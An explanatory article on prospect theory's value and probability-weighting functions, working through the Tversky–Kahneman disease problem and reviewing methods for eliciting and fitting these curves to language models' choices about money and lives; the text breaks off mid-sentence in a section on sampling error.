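# Estimating value and probability-weighting functions from language model choices about lives

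## What are value and probability-weighting functions, and what would they say about lives?

Prospect theory describes how people choose between options with uncertain outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed it in *Prospect theory* as a better description of behaviour than expected utility theory, the standard account in economics. It describes a chooser with two curves. The value function shows how much an outcome, such as winning $100 or saving 200 people, is worth to the chooser, and the probability-weighting function shows how much a stated probability influences the choice. Psychologists and economists have estimated both curves for people many times, usually from gambles over money. Researchers have recently begun to do the same for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They present a model with gambles, record its answers and look for the pair of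 curves that best reproduces them.

Nothing in the mathematics restricts the curves to money, and one of the theory's standard examples concerns lives.

### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States is preparing for a disease that will kill 600 people if nobody acts. Programme A saves 200 of them. Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 students, 72 percent chose A.

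The expected value of an option is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For programme B that is 1/3 × 600 = 200 lives, the same number A saves for certain, so someone who considered only expected value would have no reason to prefer either. Theorists once saw maximising expected value as the mark of a rational decision, but they started to modify the rule when people's decisions didn't fit it (Pachur et al., 2018, *Prospect theory reflects selective allocation of attention*).

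Expected utility theory is the best-known modification. It keeps the probabilities but replaces each outcome with its utility, a number for how good the outcome is to the chooser. If the first 200 lives saved add more utility than the next 200, and those add more than the last 200, then saving 200 people has more than a third of the utility of saving 600, so A has the higher expected utility.

But there is another way to arrive at A. Imagine a chooser who counts every life equally and who treats a one-third chance as if it were a chance of 0.29. For this chooser programme B is worth 0.29 × 600, or about 174 lives, and A wins again. Both choosers give the same answer for different reasons, and a single answer cannot separate them. (Many answers can, if the experimenter picks the questions well.)

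Tversky and Kahneman then gave 155 other students the same programmes in different words. Under programme C, 400 people will die. Under programme D, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 will. The outcomes of C and D are the same as those of A and B respectively, yet 78 percent now chose the gamble. They saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. A utility function that depends only on how many people survive cannot explain this reversal, because the numbers of survivors are the same in both versions.

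### The value function and its reference point

Prospect theory accommodates the reversal by measuring outcomes from a reference point, a neutral state to which the chooser assigns the value zero. The phrase "200 people will be saved" suggests a starting point at which all 600 are dead, so survivors count as gains. The phrase "400 people will die" suggests a starting point at which everyone is alive, so deaths count as losses. The value function v(x) then turns the gain or loss x into subjective value. Its usual form is a power function:

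v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses.

The exponent α sets the curvature of the value function. At α = 1, the 600th life saved adds as much value as the first. Below 1, each further life adds less, so with α = 0.88, saving 600 people is worth about 2.63 times as much as saving 200, rather than 3 times. This favours the sure option when the choice is between gains. When the choice is between losses, the same curvature favours the gamble, because 600 deaths are less than three times as bad as 200, and further deaths add comparatively little for a chooser who already faces 400 certain deaths.

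Loss aversion, λ, is the factor by which losses count for more than equal gains. It does not affect choices in the disease problem because, within each framing, all outcomes are on the same side of the reference point, so λ multiplies the values of both options or neither. It would matter for a programme that might save some people and kill others, such as a vaccine with a rare fatal side effect.

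### The weighting function

In expected utility theory an outcome with a 10 percent chance counts for 10 percent of its utility. In prospect theory it counts for w(0.1) of its value, where w(p) is the weight that the stated probability p carries in the choice. Impossible outcomes get a weight of 0 and certain outcomes a weight of 1. For the region between, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, proposed a form with one parameter:

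w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

At γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is somewhat below 1, as researchers usually estimate for people, the curve is steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in the middle. This gives small probabilities too much weight and moderate and large ones too little.

The weighting function is needed because a bent value function can explain the choice of programme A but not the answers to another epidemic question, which Tversky and Kahneman report in the 1981 paper. Most respondents found a sure loss of 75 lives worse than an 80 percent chance of losing 100. Most also preferred a 10 percent chance of losing 75 lives to an 8 percent chance of losing 100. The second pair of probabilities is the first pair, 100 and 80 percent, divided by ten. Under expected utility, dividing both probabilities by the same number can never reverse a preference, however curved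 the utility, but with a weighting function it can. With γ = 0.69, the 1992 estimate for money losses, lowering the probability from 100 to 80 percent reduces its weight by a third, while lowering it from 10 to 8 percent reduces its weight by only about an eighth.

Researchers also use a form from Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, who derived it from axioms about preferences. In its two-parameter version it reads

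w(p) = exp(−b(−ln p)^a).

Here a sets how strongly the curve bends away from the straight line, much as γ does, and increasing b lowers the curve. When b = 1, every curve crosses the line w(p) = p at p = 1/e, or about 0.37. The one-parameter Tversky-Kahneman form can't change the curve's bend without also changing its height. Prelec's version sets the two separately, so it can describe a chooser's insensitivity to probability separately from their pessimism about it.

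In practice the choice between the forms often matters little. With a = 0.65 and b = 1, Prelec's formula gives weights of 0.345 for a one-third chance and 0.179 for a one-tenth chance. The Tversky-Kahneman formula with γ = 0.61 gives 0.336 and 0.186. Motte (2025) notes in *Gaussian Cumulative Prospect Theory* that the common forms are hard to tell apart empirically.

### The 1992 estimates, applied to the 600

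The most familiar estimates of these parameters come from the 1992 paper. Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford. On a computer, each student chose between a gamble and each of seven sure amounts of money. A second set of amounts, more finely spaced, narrowed down the point at which the student switched. That point is the certainty equivalent, the sure outcome that the chooser finds as good as the gamble. The median certainty equivalent was $36 for a 50 percent chance of $100, well below the expected value of $50, and $14 for a 5 percent chance of $100, well above the expected value of $5.

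The authors fitted the curves to such data separately for each student and reported the medians: α = 0.88 for both gains and losses, λ = 2.25, and γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The students received $25 for taking part, whatever they chose, so these estimates come from choices about hypothetical money. The next paragraphs put lives into the formulas only to show how the formulas work. The results are not evidence about how people value lives, which separate experiments have studied.

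An all-or-nothing gamble yields x with probability p and nothing otherwise. Its certainty equivalent c is the number whose value equals the weighted value of the gamble:

c^α = w(p) · x^α, and therefore c = x · w(p)^(1/α).

For programme B, x is 600 and p is 1/3. The weight w(1/3) is about 0.336. Raising it to the power 1/0.88 gives 0.290, and multiplying that by 600 gives about 174. A chooser with the 1992 curves would find programme B as good as saving about 174 people for sure, and so would choose programme A, which saves 200.

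If the chance of saving all 600 falls to one in ten, the expected number saved is 60, but w(0.1) is about 0.186 and the certainty equivalent is about 89. The same chooser would therefore choose this gamble over saving 80 people for certain. The table shows the calculation with only the value function curved, with only the probabilities distorted, and with both.

| Chance of saving all 600 | Expected lives saved | Certainty equivalent, α = 0.88 and γ = 1 | Certainty equivalent, α = 1 and γ = 0.61 | Certainty equivalent, α = 0.88 and γ = 0.61 |
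|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 44 | 112 | 89 |
| 1/3 | 200 | 172 | 202 | 174 |
| 0.9 | 540 | 532 | 427 | 408 |

The middle row conflicts slightly with the usual explanation of the disease problem. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman attributed the preference for programme A to both curves. With their own later estimates, the weighting function contributes nothing to it, so all the caution in the 174 comes from α. Prelec reports that people's weighting curves typically cross the straight line at about 1/3, which is the probability in the problem. At nine chances in ten, almost all the caution comes from γ instead.

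In the version about deaths, both curves favour the gamble. With γ = 0.69, a two-thirds chance of losing 600 people has a weight of about 0.564, and programme D is equivalent to about 313 certain deaths. That is fewer than the 400 deaths under programme C, so the chooser gambles. If 313 of the 600 people die, 287 survive, but the same programme is equivalent to 174 certain survivors when it is described in terms of lives saved.

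A power function makes the certainty equivalent a fixed fraction of the stake. Under the formula, a one-third chance of saving everyone is therefore worth the same as saving 29 percent of them for certain, whether six people are in danger or six million. Tversky and Kahneman found that this proportionality was a good approximation for sums of up to $400, but it is an assumption when applied to lives.

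The 0.88 figure is also only one estimate among hundreds. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers and found an average curvature for gains that corresponds to an α of about 0.67. With that value and γ still at 0.61, programme B would be worth about 118 lives instead of 174. In a later version, *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters* (2025), they call the variation between studies "vast" and report that how experimenters asked the questions is among its strongest predictors. Later estimates of loss aversion are closer to the 1992 figure of 2.25. Brown, Imai and colleagues found a mean λ of 1.955 across 607 estimates.

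### What a fitted curve is, and why fit one to a language model

Researchers who fit these curves observe only choices, and the parameters summarise those choices. A chooser with α = 0.88 and γ = 0.61 makes roughly the choices the formulas predict. This does not show that the chooser believes the 600th life matters less than the first, or feels anything about either. Tversky and Kahneman presented the theory as a description of how people choose, not how they ought to, and in 1981 they called it "approximate, incomplete, and simplified".

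Researchers disagree about what produces these curves even in people. Pachur et al. link them to how people allocate attention. Imai and colleagues review work in which the difficulty of the task produces apparent distortions of probability. One of these experiments removed all risk and kept only the complexity, and participants still showed much the same insensitivity. If difficulty with arithmetic can produce a γ below 1 in people, then such a γ is a poor guide to a language model's values.

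Researchers have had more than one reason to want such curves for models. Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, wanted cheap substitutes for human subjects. They offered GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, a second $5 bet at even odds. GPT-4 accepted in three of ten runs after winning the first bet and in all ten after losing it. A simulated agent trained on GPT-4's answers behaved much like one built from the 1992 human estimates. For this purpose, the model only needs to resemble people, so it doesn't matter if it has merely memorised how they behave.

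Users of a model that advises on rescue, triage or safety policy need to know what it will recommend in cases that nobody has tried, and a curve that fits its choices can predict those recommendations. An adviser with the 1992 parameters would recommend 180 certain rescues over a one-third chance of saving 600 people, which gives up 20 lives in expectation. It would also recommend a one-tenth chance of saving 600 over 80 certain rescues, which again gives up 20. Telling it to be less cautious would improve the first recommendation and make the second worse. A departure from expected value is not by itself a mistake, and one can defend a preference for certain rescue on ethical grounds. It is much harder to defend advice that changes when the same outcome for 600 people is described as "400 will die" instead of "200 will be saved".

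Safety policy adds a difficulty because much of it concerns small probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out in 1981 that a weighting function of this shape makes a cut in risk from 1 percent to zero look more valuable than a cut from 2 percent to 1 percent, though both prevent the same expected harm. An adviser with such a curve would favour measures that eliminate one hazard over measures that reduce a larger one by the same amount. It is hard to tell from the formula how strong this preference would be, because in their 1992 paper they endorsed the one-parameter form only for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and warned that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether.

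## How are the answers elicited from a model and the curves fitted to them?

To find out whether an adviser has curves like these, researchers need its answers to many gambles. They ask the model to name a certainty equivalent, show it a list of sure amounts to accept or reject, or offer the gamble against one sure amount at a time and repeat each choice many times. Repeating a choice is informative because a language model draws each word of its answer from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different choices. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the answer hardly ever changes.

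### Asking for the number

The most direct method is to describe a gamble, such as a one-third chance of $600, and ask which sure amount would be exactly as good. Each answer is a certainty equivalent, and the formula c = x · w(p)^(1/α) links it to the parameters. The method needs few runs, but a model can answer $200 by multiplying one third by $600. The fit then gives α = 1 and γ = 1, even if the same model would choose a certain $180 over the gamble.

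The wording matters too. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, put a question of this kind to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They call the answers certainty equivalents, but their prompt gives the model $100 of starting capital and asks for the most it would pay to play. A price is a different quantity, because a buyer who pays and wins nothing has lost money. If the buyer sees it that way, prospect theory puts the highest acceptable price c at the point where

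w⁺(p) · (x − c)^α = λ · w⁻(1 − p) · c^α,

with w⁺ and w⁻ as the weighting functions for gains and losses. For a 50 percent chance of $100 and the 1992 human parameters, this price is about $27, while the certainty equivalent is about $37. A researcher who fits the price as if it were a certainty equivalent will put the missing $10 down to α or γ, although loss aversion produces it.

*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) points out that an experimenter can also fix the sure amount and ask for one of the amounts in the gamble, such as the prize that would make a one-third chance of winning it as good as $200 for certain.

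### Offering a list of sure amounts

In a multiple price list, the experimenter shows the model a gamble with several sure amounts and asks it to accept or reject each amount in place of the gamble, so the model never has to produce a number. A consistent chooser switches once, from rejecting the low amounts to accepting the high ones. The certainty equivalent lies between the highest amount rejected and the lowest accepted. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 procedure was a version of this method.

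In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) applied the procedure to language models. They used 56 gambles over gains, losses and mixtures of both, with seven sure amounts for each, and ran every prompt 100 times at temperature 1. The model had to mark each of the seven amounts "accept" or "reject" and then give a reason.

Before fitting any curves, the researchers tested whether each model switched only once within an answer. A model that rejects $50, accepts $60 and rejects $70 has no certainty equivalent to fit. They required more than 80 percent of a model's answers to be valid. This is a demanding standard, because only 8 of the 128 possible patterns are valid and random choices would rarely produce one. Of nine models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 failed.

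They then fitted α, γ and λ by nonlinear least squares, which minimizes the total squared distance between the predicted and observed certainty equivalents, using separate exponents and weighting parameters for gains and losses. For gains, neither model distorted probabilities, and both were less risk-averse than people. For losses, GPT-4 Turbo distorted probabilities more than people do and tended to gamble, as people do, whereas GPT-4 avoided risk. Loss aversion was generally weaker than in people. GPT-4 Turbo's answers about losses were also less stable, and some of its choices contradicted the strategy it gave to explain them. The design is still in use, but the results are mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has since replaced both models.

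The prompt gives the expected value of each gamble, which makes the results for gains hard to interpret. In the example that Ross and colleagues publish, the prompt describes a gamble that costs $50 with 10 percent probability and $100 with 90 percent, then gives the expected value as −$95. A model can answer the whole list by comparing each sure amount with that figure, and its fitted curves will then be straight. They checked whether the results survived changes to the answer format and to the order and labels of the options, but they kept the expected value in the prompt during these checks. The expected value can't have determined every answer, since GPT-4 Turbo departed from it for losses. But the straight curves for gains may show only that both models used the number they were given.

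In the same example, a single list is not enough to distinguish a chooser who follows expected value from one with the 1992 human parameters. The list's seven sure losses are $50, $52.60, $56.41, $62.01, $70.23, $82.29 and $100. The first chooser finds the gamble as bad as losing $95 and the second finds it as bad as losing about $88, so both accept the first six sure losses and reject the last. Tversky and Kahneman's second, finer list avoids this problem.

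Ross and colleagues report that the fitted curves explain 99 percent of the variance in GPT-4's certainty equivalents and 92 percent in GPT-4 Turbo's. These figures are weak evidence of a good fit, because certainty equivalents vary mostly with the size of the stake, and any sensible rule predicts that variation. For example, a chooser with the 1992 parameters could be given 24 all-or-nothing gambles, each with a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of winning or losing $50, $100, $200 or $400. Expected value alone would explain about 93 percent of the variance in that chooser's certainty equivalents, though it gets both the curvature and the weighting wrong.

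### Repeating a binary choice

The experimenter can instead offer the gamble against a single sure amount, run that prompt many times, and record the sampled choice frequency, the share of runs in which the model gambles. The next step is to repeat this with other sure amounts. Suppose a model takes a one-third chance of $600 in 70 percent of runs when the alternative is $150, and in 20 percent when it is $200. The certainty equivalent is the amount at which the share would be 50 percent. Drawing a straight line between the two points gives

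c = 150 + (70 − 50)/(70 − 20) × (200 − 150) = $170.

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, used this approach with Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They ran each choice 100 times at temperature 1, took the point of indifference as the certainty equivalent and fitted the curves by least squares, as Ross and colleagues did.

Repeated choices require 39,200 prompts (seven sure amounts for each of 56 gambles, at 100 runs each), whereas a list needs 5,600. In return, the experimenter learns which option the model prefers and how firmly. If the share falls slowly from 100 percent to 0 as the sure amount rises, the model is only weakly sensitive to the difference in value. If it drops at once, the data give only an interval for the certainty equivalent, as a list does.

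The 50 percent point is well defined only if the share moves in one direction. In *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used such points to find out what probability a model attaches to expressions like "very likely". They had the model choose between a stated chance of $100 and a chance of $100 described in words, and varied the stated chance. In a first attempt, with longer phrases, the shares rose and fell several times and crossed 50 percent more than once. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B preferred a 15 percent chance of the money to a chance described as "extremely certain". They had to start again with simpler expressions.

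### Do the methods agree?

People's choices often disagree with their valuations. In an experiment in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), participants made 16 direct choices between options and also valued options by their certainty equivalents. They mostly chose the less risky lotteries, yet on average they put higher values on the riskier ones. The same people would therefore seem cautious or bold depending on which method an experimenter used. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* describes such inconsistencies as only apparent, since noise can affect choices and valuations differently.

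The study by Zhu and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison for a language model, because it gave Gemma both the pricing question and a binary task with the same gambles. Every gamble paid $0, $50 or $100, with varying probabilities. In the binary task, the model chose between two gambles. The chosen gamble stayed, a randomly generated one replaced the other, and the model chose again, with no record of earlier choices in the prompt. The researchers mapped the model's preferences from how often it chose each gamble over 3,000 choices, and drew a second map from the prices it named.

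The map from choices had much finer gradations than the coarse map from prices. Part of this difference could come from the logistic choice rule described below. If the model follows that rule, how often it chooses a gamble in the binary task grows exponentially with the gamble's value, so even a perfectly consistent model would produce two maps with different gradients, though the same gambles would rank highest on both.

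For each map, Zhu and colleagues also computed the pattern of activity at each layer of the network that best predicted it. They used this pattern as a "steering vector", which they could add to the model's activity to make the model bolder or more cautious. If the maps had differed only in their units, the two vectors would have been almost identical at every layer, but their correlation was −0.63 at layer 1, 0.04 at layer 10, 0.48 at layer 25 and 0.64 at layer 41. Both vectors shifted the model's choices between gambles and sure amounts in the intended direction, so both methods had captured something about risk. The vector from choices had the larger effect on the model's ratings of everyday risks, such as cheating in an exam. The two methods therefore agree partially at best, and the comparison concerns prices rather than true certainty equivalents. The map from choices did not resemble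 the pattern that either expected utility or prospect theory predicts.

A model that sees seven amounts at once in a list can compare them with each other, which may affect its answers. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how winning or losing various sums would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50, and fitted a power function to the ratings. When two models, gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5, rated each sum in a separate prompt, the exponent was only about 0.16 to 0.20, so a large win was rated hardly higher than a small one. When they rated all the sums in a single prompt, the exponent rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. These are ratings of feelings, not choices, but they suggest that a list and a series of separate choices may give different values of α. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) also distinguishes between asking about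 each pair in turn and showing the whole list. It presents every pair equally often in both orders, since models can favour an option for its position.

### From choices to parameters

With choice data, the experimenter doesn't need certainty equivalents at all and can fit the curves to the choices themselves. This requires a rule that turns a difference in value into a probability of choosing. The usual one is the logistic rule. For an all-or-nothing gamble against a sure outcome s, it reads

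P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ · [w(p) · x^α − s^α])).

If the two options have equal value, the chooser picks each with 50 percent probability, so the 50 percent point is the certainty equivalent. The choice sensitivity μ sets how sharply the probability changes as the difference in value grows. With the 1992 parameters, a one-third chance of $600 has a value of about 93.6 and a sure $200 has a value of about 105.9. The chooser gambles in 47 percent of runs at μ = 0.01, in 23 percent at μ = 0.1, and almost never at μ = 1.

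The experimenter then looks for the parameters that make the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. If the model gambled in k of n runs of a given prompt, the contribution of that prompt to the logarithm of the likelihood is

k · ln P(gamble) + (n − k) · ln(1 − P(gamble)),

and the total is the sum over all prompts. Suppose the model gambled in 20 of 100 runs of the example. The parameters with μ = 0.1, which predict 23 percent, give −50.2. A coin flip gives −69.3. No prediction can do better than −50.0, the score for predicting exactly 20 percent.

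The rule has several variants. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) adds lapses, which are runs in which the model picks an option at random regardless of the values. If ε is the share of lapses, the probability of gambling becomes (1 − ε) times the logistic probability plus ε/2. This doesn't move the 50 percent point, but it keeps a few random answers from lowering the estimated sensitivity across all choices. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) minimises the squared difference between predicted and observed probabilities instead of maximising the likelihood. One version of its model has separate sensitivities for gains and losses and uses their ratio as a substitute for λ.

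### Thirty-five lottery pairs and seven models

Wang and colleagues fitted the curves directly to choices, without certainty equivalents. They took 35 pairs of lotteries from a questionnaire that Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen used in Vietnam for a study published in 2010. The questionnaire divides the pairs into three series. Each pair has a safer option, K, and a riskier one, U.

In the first series of 14 pairs, K pays $40 with 30 percent probability and $10 otherwise. U has a 10 percent chance of a prize that rises from $68 to $1,700, and pays $5 otherwise. A chooser who follows expected value switches to U at the seventh pair, where the prize reaches $150. A chooser with the 1992 human parameters overweights the 10 percent chance and switches at the fourth pair, where the prize is $93. In the second series, also of 14 pairs, K pays $40 with 90 percent probability and $30 otherwise, while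 U has a 70 percent chance of a prize that rises from $54 to $130, and pays $5 otherwise. U has the higher expected value in every pair, but the chooser with the 1992 parameters underweights the 70 percent chance and does not switch until the eighth pair, where the prize is $72. Both α and γ affect the switching point in each series, so estimating them requires both series. The third series, seven pairs with equal chances of winning and losing, determines λ.

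The models answered every pair 256 times at temperature 0.7, in random order, and were told to reply with a label and no reasoning. The exceptions were gpt-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which were allowed to reason but told not to calculate expected values, whereas Ross and colleagues had supplied those values. Earlier choices stayed in the prompt, so the runs were not fully independent. The fit used maximum likelihood and the logistic rule without μ, which amounts to setting μ = 1 and can distort the other parameters.

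To judge the fit, they used two measures. The mean absolute error is the average gap between the predicted and the observed share of K choices. McFadden's pseudo-R² compares the log-likelihood of the fitted model with that of a coin flip:

pseudo-R² = 1 − ln L(fitted model) / ln L(coin flip).

A fit counted as reliable if its error was at most 0.20 and its pseudo-R² was at least 0.10. The table gives the estimates for choices with numerical probabilities. In the Vietnamese study, the estimates for humans were α = 0.67, λ = 2.63 and γ = 0.685.

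| Model | α | λ | γ | Mean absolute error | Pseudo-R² | Meets both criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.585 | 0.01 | 0.753 | 0.332 | 0.092 | no |
| Mistral-7B | 0.534 | 0.57 | 0.577 | 0.155 | 0.132 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.429 | 0.01 | 3.645 | 0.047 | 0.116 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.503 | 1.909 | 0.896 | 0.257 | 0.067 | no |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.598 | 1.213 | 0.867 | 0.161 | 0.225 | yes |
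| gpt-5-mini | 0.447 | 4.00 | 2.888 | 0.115 | 0.206 | yes |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.495 | 1.499 | 0.814 | 0.134 | 0.225 | yes |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B fail both criteria. Three of the λ values are not real estimates, because the search kept λ between 0.01 and 4.00 and stopped at one of these limits for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-5-mini. These models' choices in the third series probably follow no pattern that λ can describe. A value of 0.01 could also mean that the model is practically indifferent to losing money, but that is less likely. Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-5-mini nevertheless pass the criteria. Both also have extreme values of γ. With Qwen2.5-7B's value of 3.645, a 30 percent chance gets a weight of less than 2 percent.

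The confidence intervals don't show this kind of failure. They come from a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new choices from the fitted model, refits the curves to them and measures how much the parameters vary. The intervals therefore show how precise the estimates would be if the model were correct. For Llama-3.1-8B, the interval for α runs from 0.578 to 0.592, although the predicted choice shares are off by 33 percentage points on average.

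Wang and colleagues then replaced the numerical probabilities with expressions to which the same model attached roughly the same probabilities. If the parameters described a stable attitude to risk, they should have changed little. For most models α stayed roughly the same, but λ and γ moved considerably. When the riskier options used words, λ for Qwen2.5-32B rose from 1.21 to 2.01 and γ fell from 0.87 to 0.61. The fit broke down most clearly for Qwen2.5-7B. When the team changed only the safer options in the first two series, the model's λ jumped from the lower limit to the upper one, with an interval from 0.01 to 4.00, even though the pairs that involve losses had not changed. Its fitted α was 0.01, which makes all prizes worth practically the same, so the data can't determine λ. Wang and colleagues conclude that prospect theory does not describe these models consistently, and that researchers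 should check the fit before they interpret the parameters.

### What a good fit has to beat

A pseudo-R² of 0.225 shows that the curves predict choices better than a coin flip, but a model that simply calculated expected values could produce such a figure too. Wang and colleagues say they don't claim that prospect theory is better than other decision models. A study making that claim would have to fit the simpler rules to the same choices. These rules differ only in the advantage they assign to the gamble, which replaces the bracket above in the logistic rule.

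| Rule | Advantage of the gamble over the sure outcome | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | p · x − s | μ |
| Expected utility | p · x^α − s^α | μ, α |
| Fixed preference for the sure option | p · x − s − b | μ, b |
| Prospect theory | w(p) · x^α − s^α | μ, α, γ |

In the third rule, b is a fixed bonus that the chooser gives to any sure option. This rule is a plausible explanation of language models' choices. When Marks and Vollberg offered nine models gambles and sure amounts with the same expected value, all but gpt-4o-mini took the gamble on only 11 to 38 percent of trials. A value function with α below 1 produces this caution, but so does a bonus for certainty. The two explanations predict different choices at other stakes and probabilities, so the experimenter needs to vary both the stakes and the probabilities.

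Prospect theory will always fit at least as well as expected value and expected utility, because it contains them as special cases. Researchers therefore compare the theories with a score such as the Bayesian information criterion, which is the number of parameters times the logarithm of the number of observations, minus twice the log-likelihood. Lower is better, so an extra parameter must improve the fit enough to offset its penalty. By this score, prospect theory fitted best for eight of the nine models that Marks and Vollberg tested, with a pseudo-R² of up to 0.81 and correct predictions for 73 to 95 percent of choices. No rule fitted the ninth, llama-4-maverick, well. The criterion is less reliable when prompts are repeated, because it counts 256 runs of one question as 256 observations, even though the repeats add no information about how the model would answer a different question.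 Predicting choices for gambles left out of the fit is a stricter test.

Pseudo-R² values from different studies are hard to compare because the highest possible value depends on how consistently the model makes the same choice when a prompt is repeated. If a model takes the gamble in 80 percent of runs of one prompt and 20 percent of another, predicting both shares perfectly gives a pseudo-R² of only 0.28. At 70 and 30 percent, it gives 0.12, barely above Wang and colleagues' threshold. This would explain why Qwen2.5-7B has the smallest mean error in their table but a pseudo-R² of only 0.116. A model with low sensitivity can fall below the threshold even if the curves describe it perfectly.

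### From a money prompt to a lives prompt

Zhu and colleagues tested their steering with a choice between a 5 percent chance of $100 and $5 for certain. In a version about lives, option A saves five people for certain, and option B has a 5 percent chance of saving 100 people and a 95 percent chance of saving nobody. The formulas stay the same, but the experimenter has to decide several things that are implicit in the prompt about money.

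In the money prompt, the model receives the imagined winnings. In the lives prompt, someone else benefits, and the model can be cast as the person who decides, an adviser to that person or an automatic system that carries out a policy. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) asks the model which of two treatments for a deadly disease it would prefer if it were a doctor. The role can change the answers. When Ross and colleagues asked GPT-4 to play a teenager or a senior citizen, its loss aversion changed differently than when they asked it to advise one. For a system that people will consult about rescue or triage, a prompt that asks for advice is closer to the intended use.

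The prompt must also make clear what happens to everyone else. Someone who wins $0 keeps what they had before, but "nobody is saved" leaves open whether the 100 people die. It is also unclear from the prompt whether the five people in option A are among those 100. One variation in *Alignment Revisited* changes "100 individuals are saved" to "200 individuals die". These outcomes are the same only if 300 people have the disease, so the prompt has to include the total. Without it, a change in the model's answer could be a framing effect or a reasonable response to different facts.

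The chance in option B must apply to the whole group at once. If each of the 100 people had a separate 5 percent chance of survival, between one and ten would survive about 98 percent of the time. The expected number would still be five, but the gamble would no longer be all-or-nothing, so someone who dislikes risk would have little reason to avoid it.

Some questions about money don't translate well into questions about lives. Asking how much of its $100 a model would pay for a gamble becomes asking how many of 100 safe people it would give up for a chance to save others, which brings in the ethics of sacrificing people. A direct question about lives should instead ask how many people saved for certain would be exactly as good as the gamble. The experimenter also has to decide whether to let the model reason and whether to supply the expected number of lives saved. If the prompt lists "expected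 lives saved: 5" beside both options, the model may simply rate them equal.

The last decision is how to treat answers that contain no choice. These are a minor problem when the choices are about money. Corazzini and colleagues excluded unclear answers, which made up less than 2 percent of the total, and Marks and Vollberg lost 39 choices in their main data to unreadable replies and failed calls. A model asked to decide who lives has more reason to decline or to discuss both options without choosing. Software can also misread replies that do contain an answer. In an audit, Marks and Vollberg found that their software, which took the last number in a reply as the rating, had recorded numbers from grok-4.3's explanations when the model answered first and explained afterwards.

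Suppose that in 100 runs the model chooses the sure option 40 times and the gamble 20 times, and refuses 40 times. If the experimenter drops the refusals, the share of gambles is 33 percent. If refusals count as choosing the sure option, it is 20 percent, and if they count as gambles, it is 60 percent. Because this range includes 50 percent, the experimenter can't tell whether the sure number of lives is above or below the certainty equivalent. Demanding a one-letter answer makes refusals rarer, but the model might not be given that instruction in actual use. Reporting the number of refusals for each prompt, and fitting the curves with all refusals counted first as sure choices and then as gambles, shows how much the parameters depend on the treatment of refusals.

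## Should choice probabilities come from sampled answers or from token probabilities?

An experimenter can estimate a choice probability by running a prompt 100 times and counting the answers, but the model computes that probability on every run. A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Before each token, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, and the software then draws one token. If the prompt asks for only "A" (the gamble) or "B" (the sure outcome), the experimenter can read the token probability of "A" before the draw, which takes one run instead of 100. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that experiments with people can only approximate such a number by repeating the question.

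### When the two measures agree

If a model answers immediately with a single letter at temperature 1, the software draws "A" with its token probability, so the sampled choice frequency converges on that probability. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) proves this and shows that the token probability is the more efficient estimate. Tokens other than "A" and "B" usually receive a little probability, so researchers divide the probability of "A" by the combined probability of "A" and "B". Dropping invalid answers makes the same correction for sampled choices.

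Sampled answers and token probabilities give different estimates when the model reasons before it answers, because the token probability then depends on the reasoning the model happened to write. If q(r) is the probability of "A" after reasoning r, the choice probability is the average of q(r) over all the reasoning the model could have written, weighted by how likely it was to write each r.

Suppose that in 60 percent of runs a model calculates expected values and then gives "A" a probability of 0.99. In the other 40 percent it dwells on the chance that nobody is saved, and gives "A" a probability of 0.01. The choice probability is

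0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598,

but a single reading gives either 0.99 or 0.01. The experimenter has to average readings over many runs, and this is barely more precise than counting the answers. In the example it saves about 4 percent of the runs. The saving is large only if the reasoning leaves the choice open.

Some models don't deliberate but still write a few words before their choice, as in "I would choose option B". *From Model Choice to Model Belief* calls the first token that settles the choice the "pivot token". The experimenter can read the choice probabilities at that token, although they depend on the words before it.

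### What ten identical answers leave open

A sampled choice frequency from n runs has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n),

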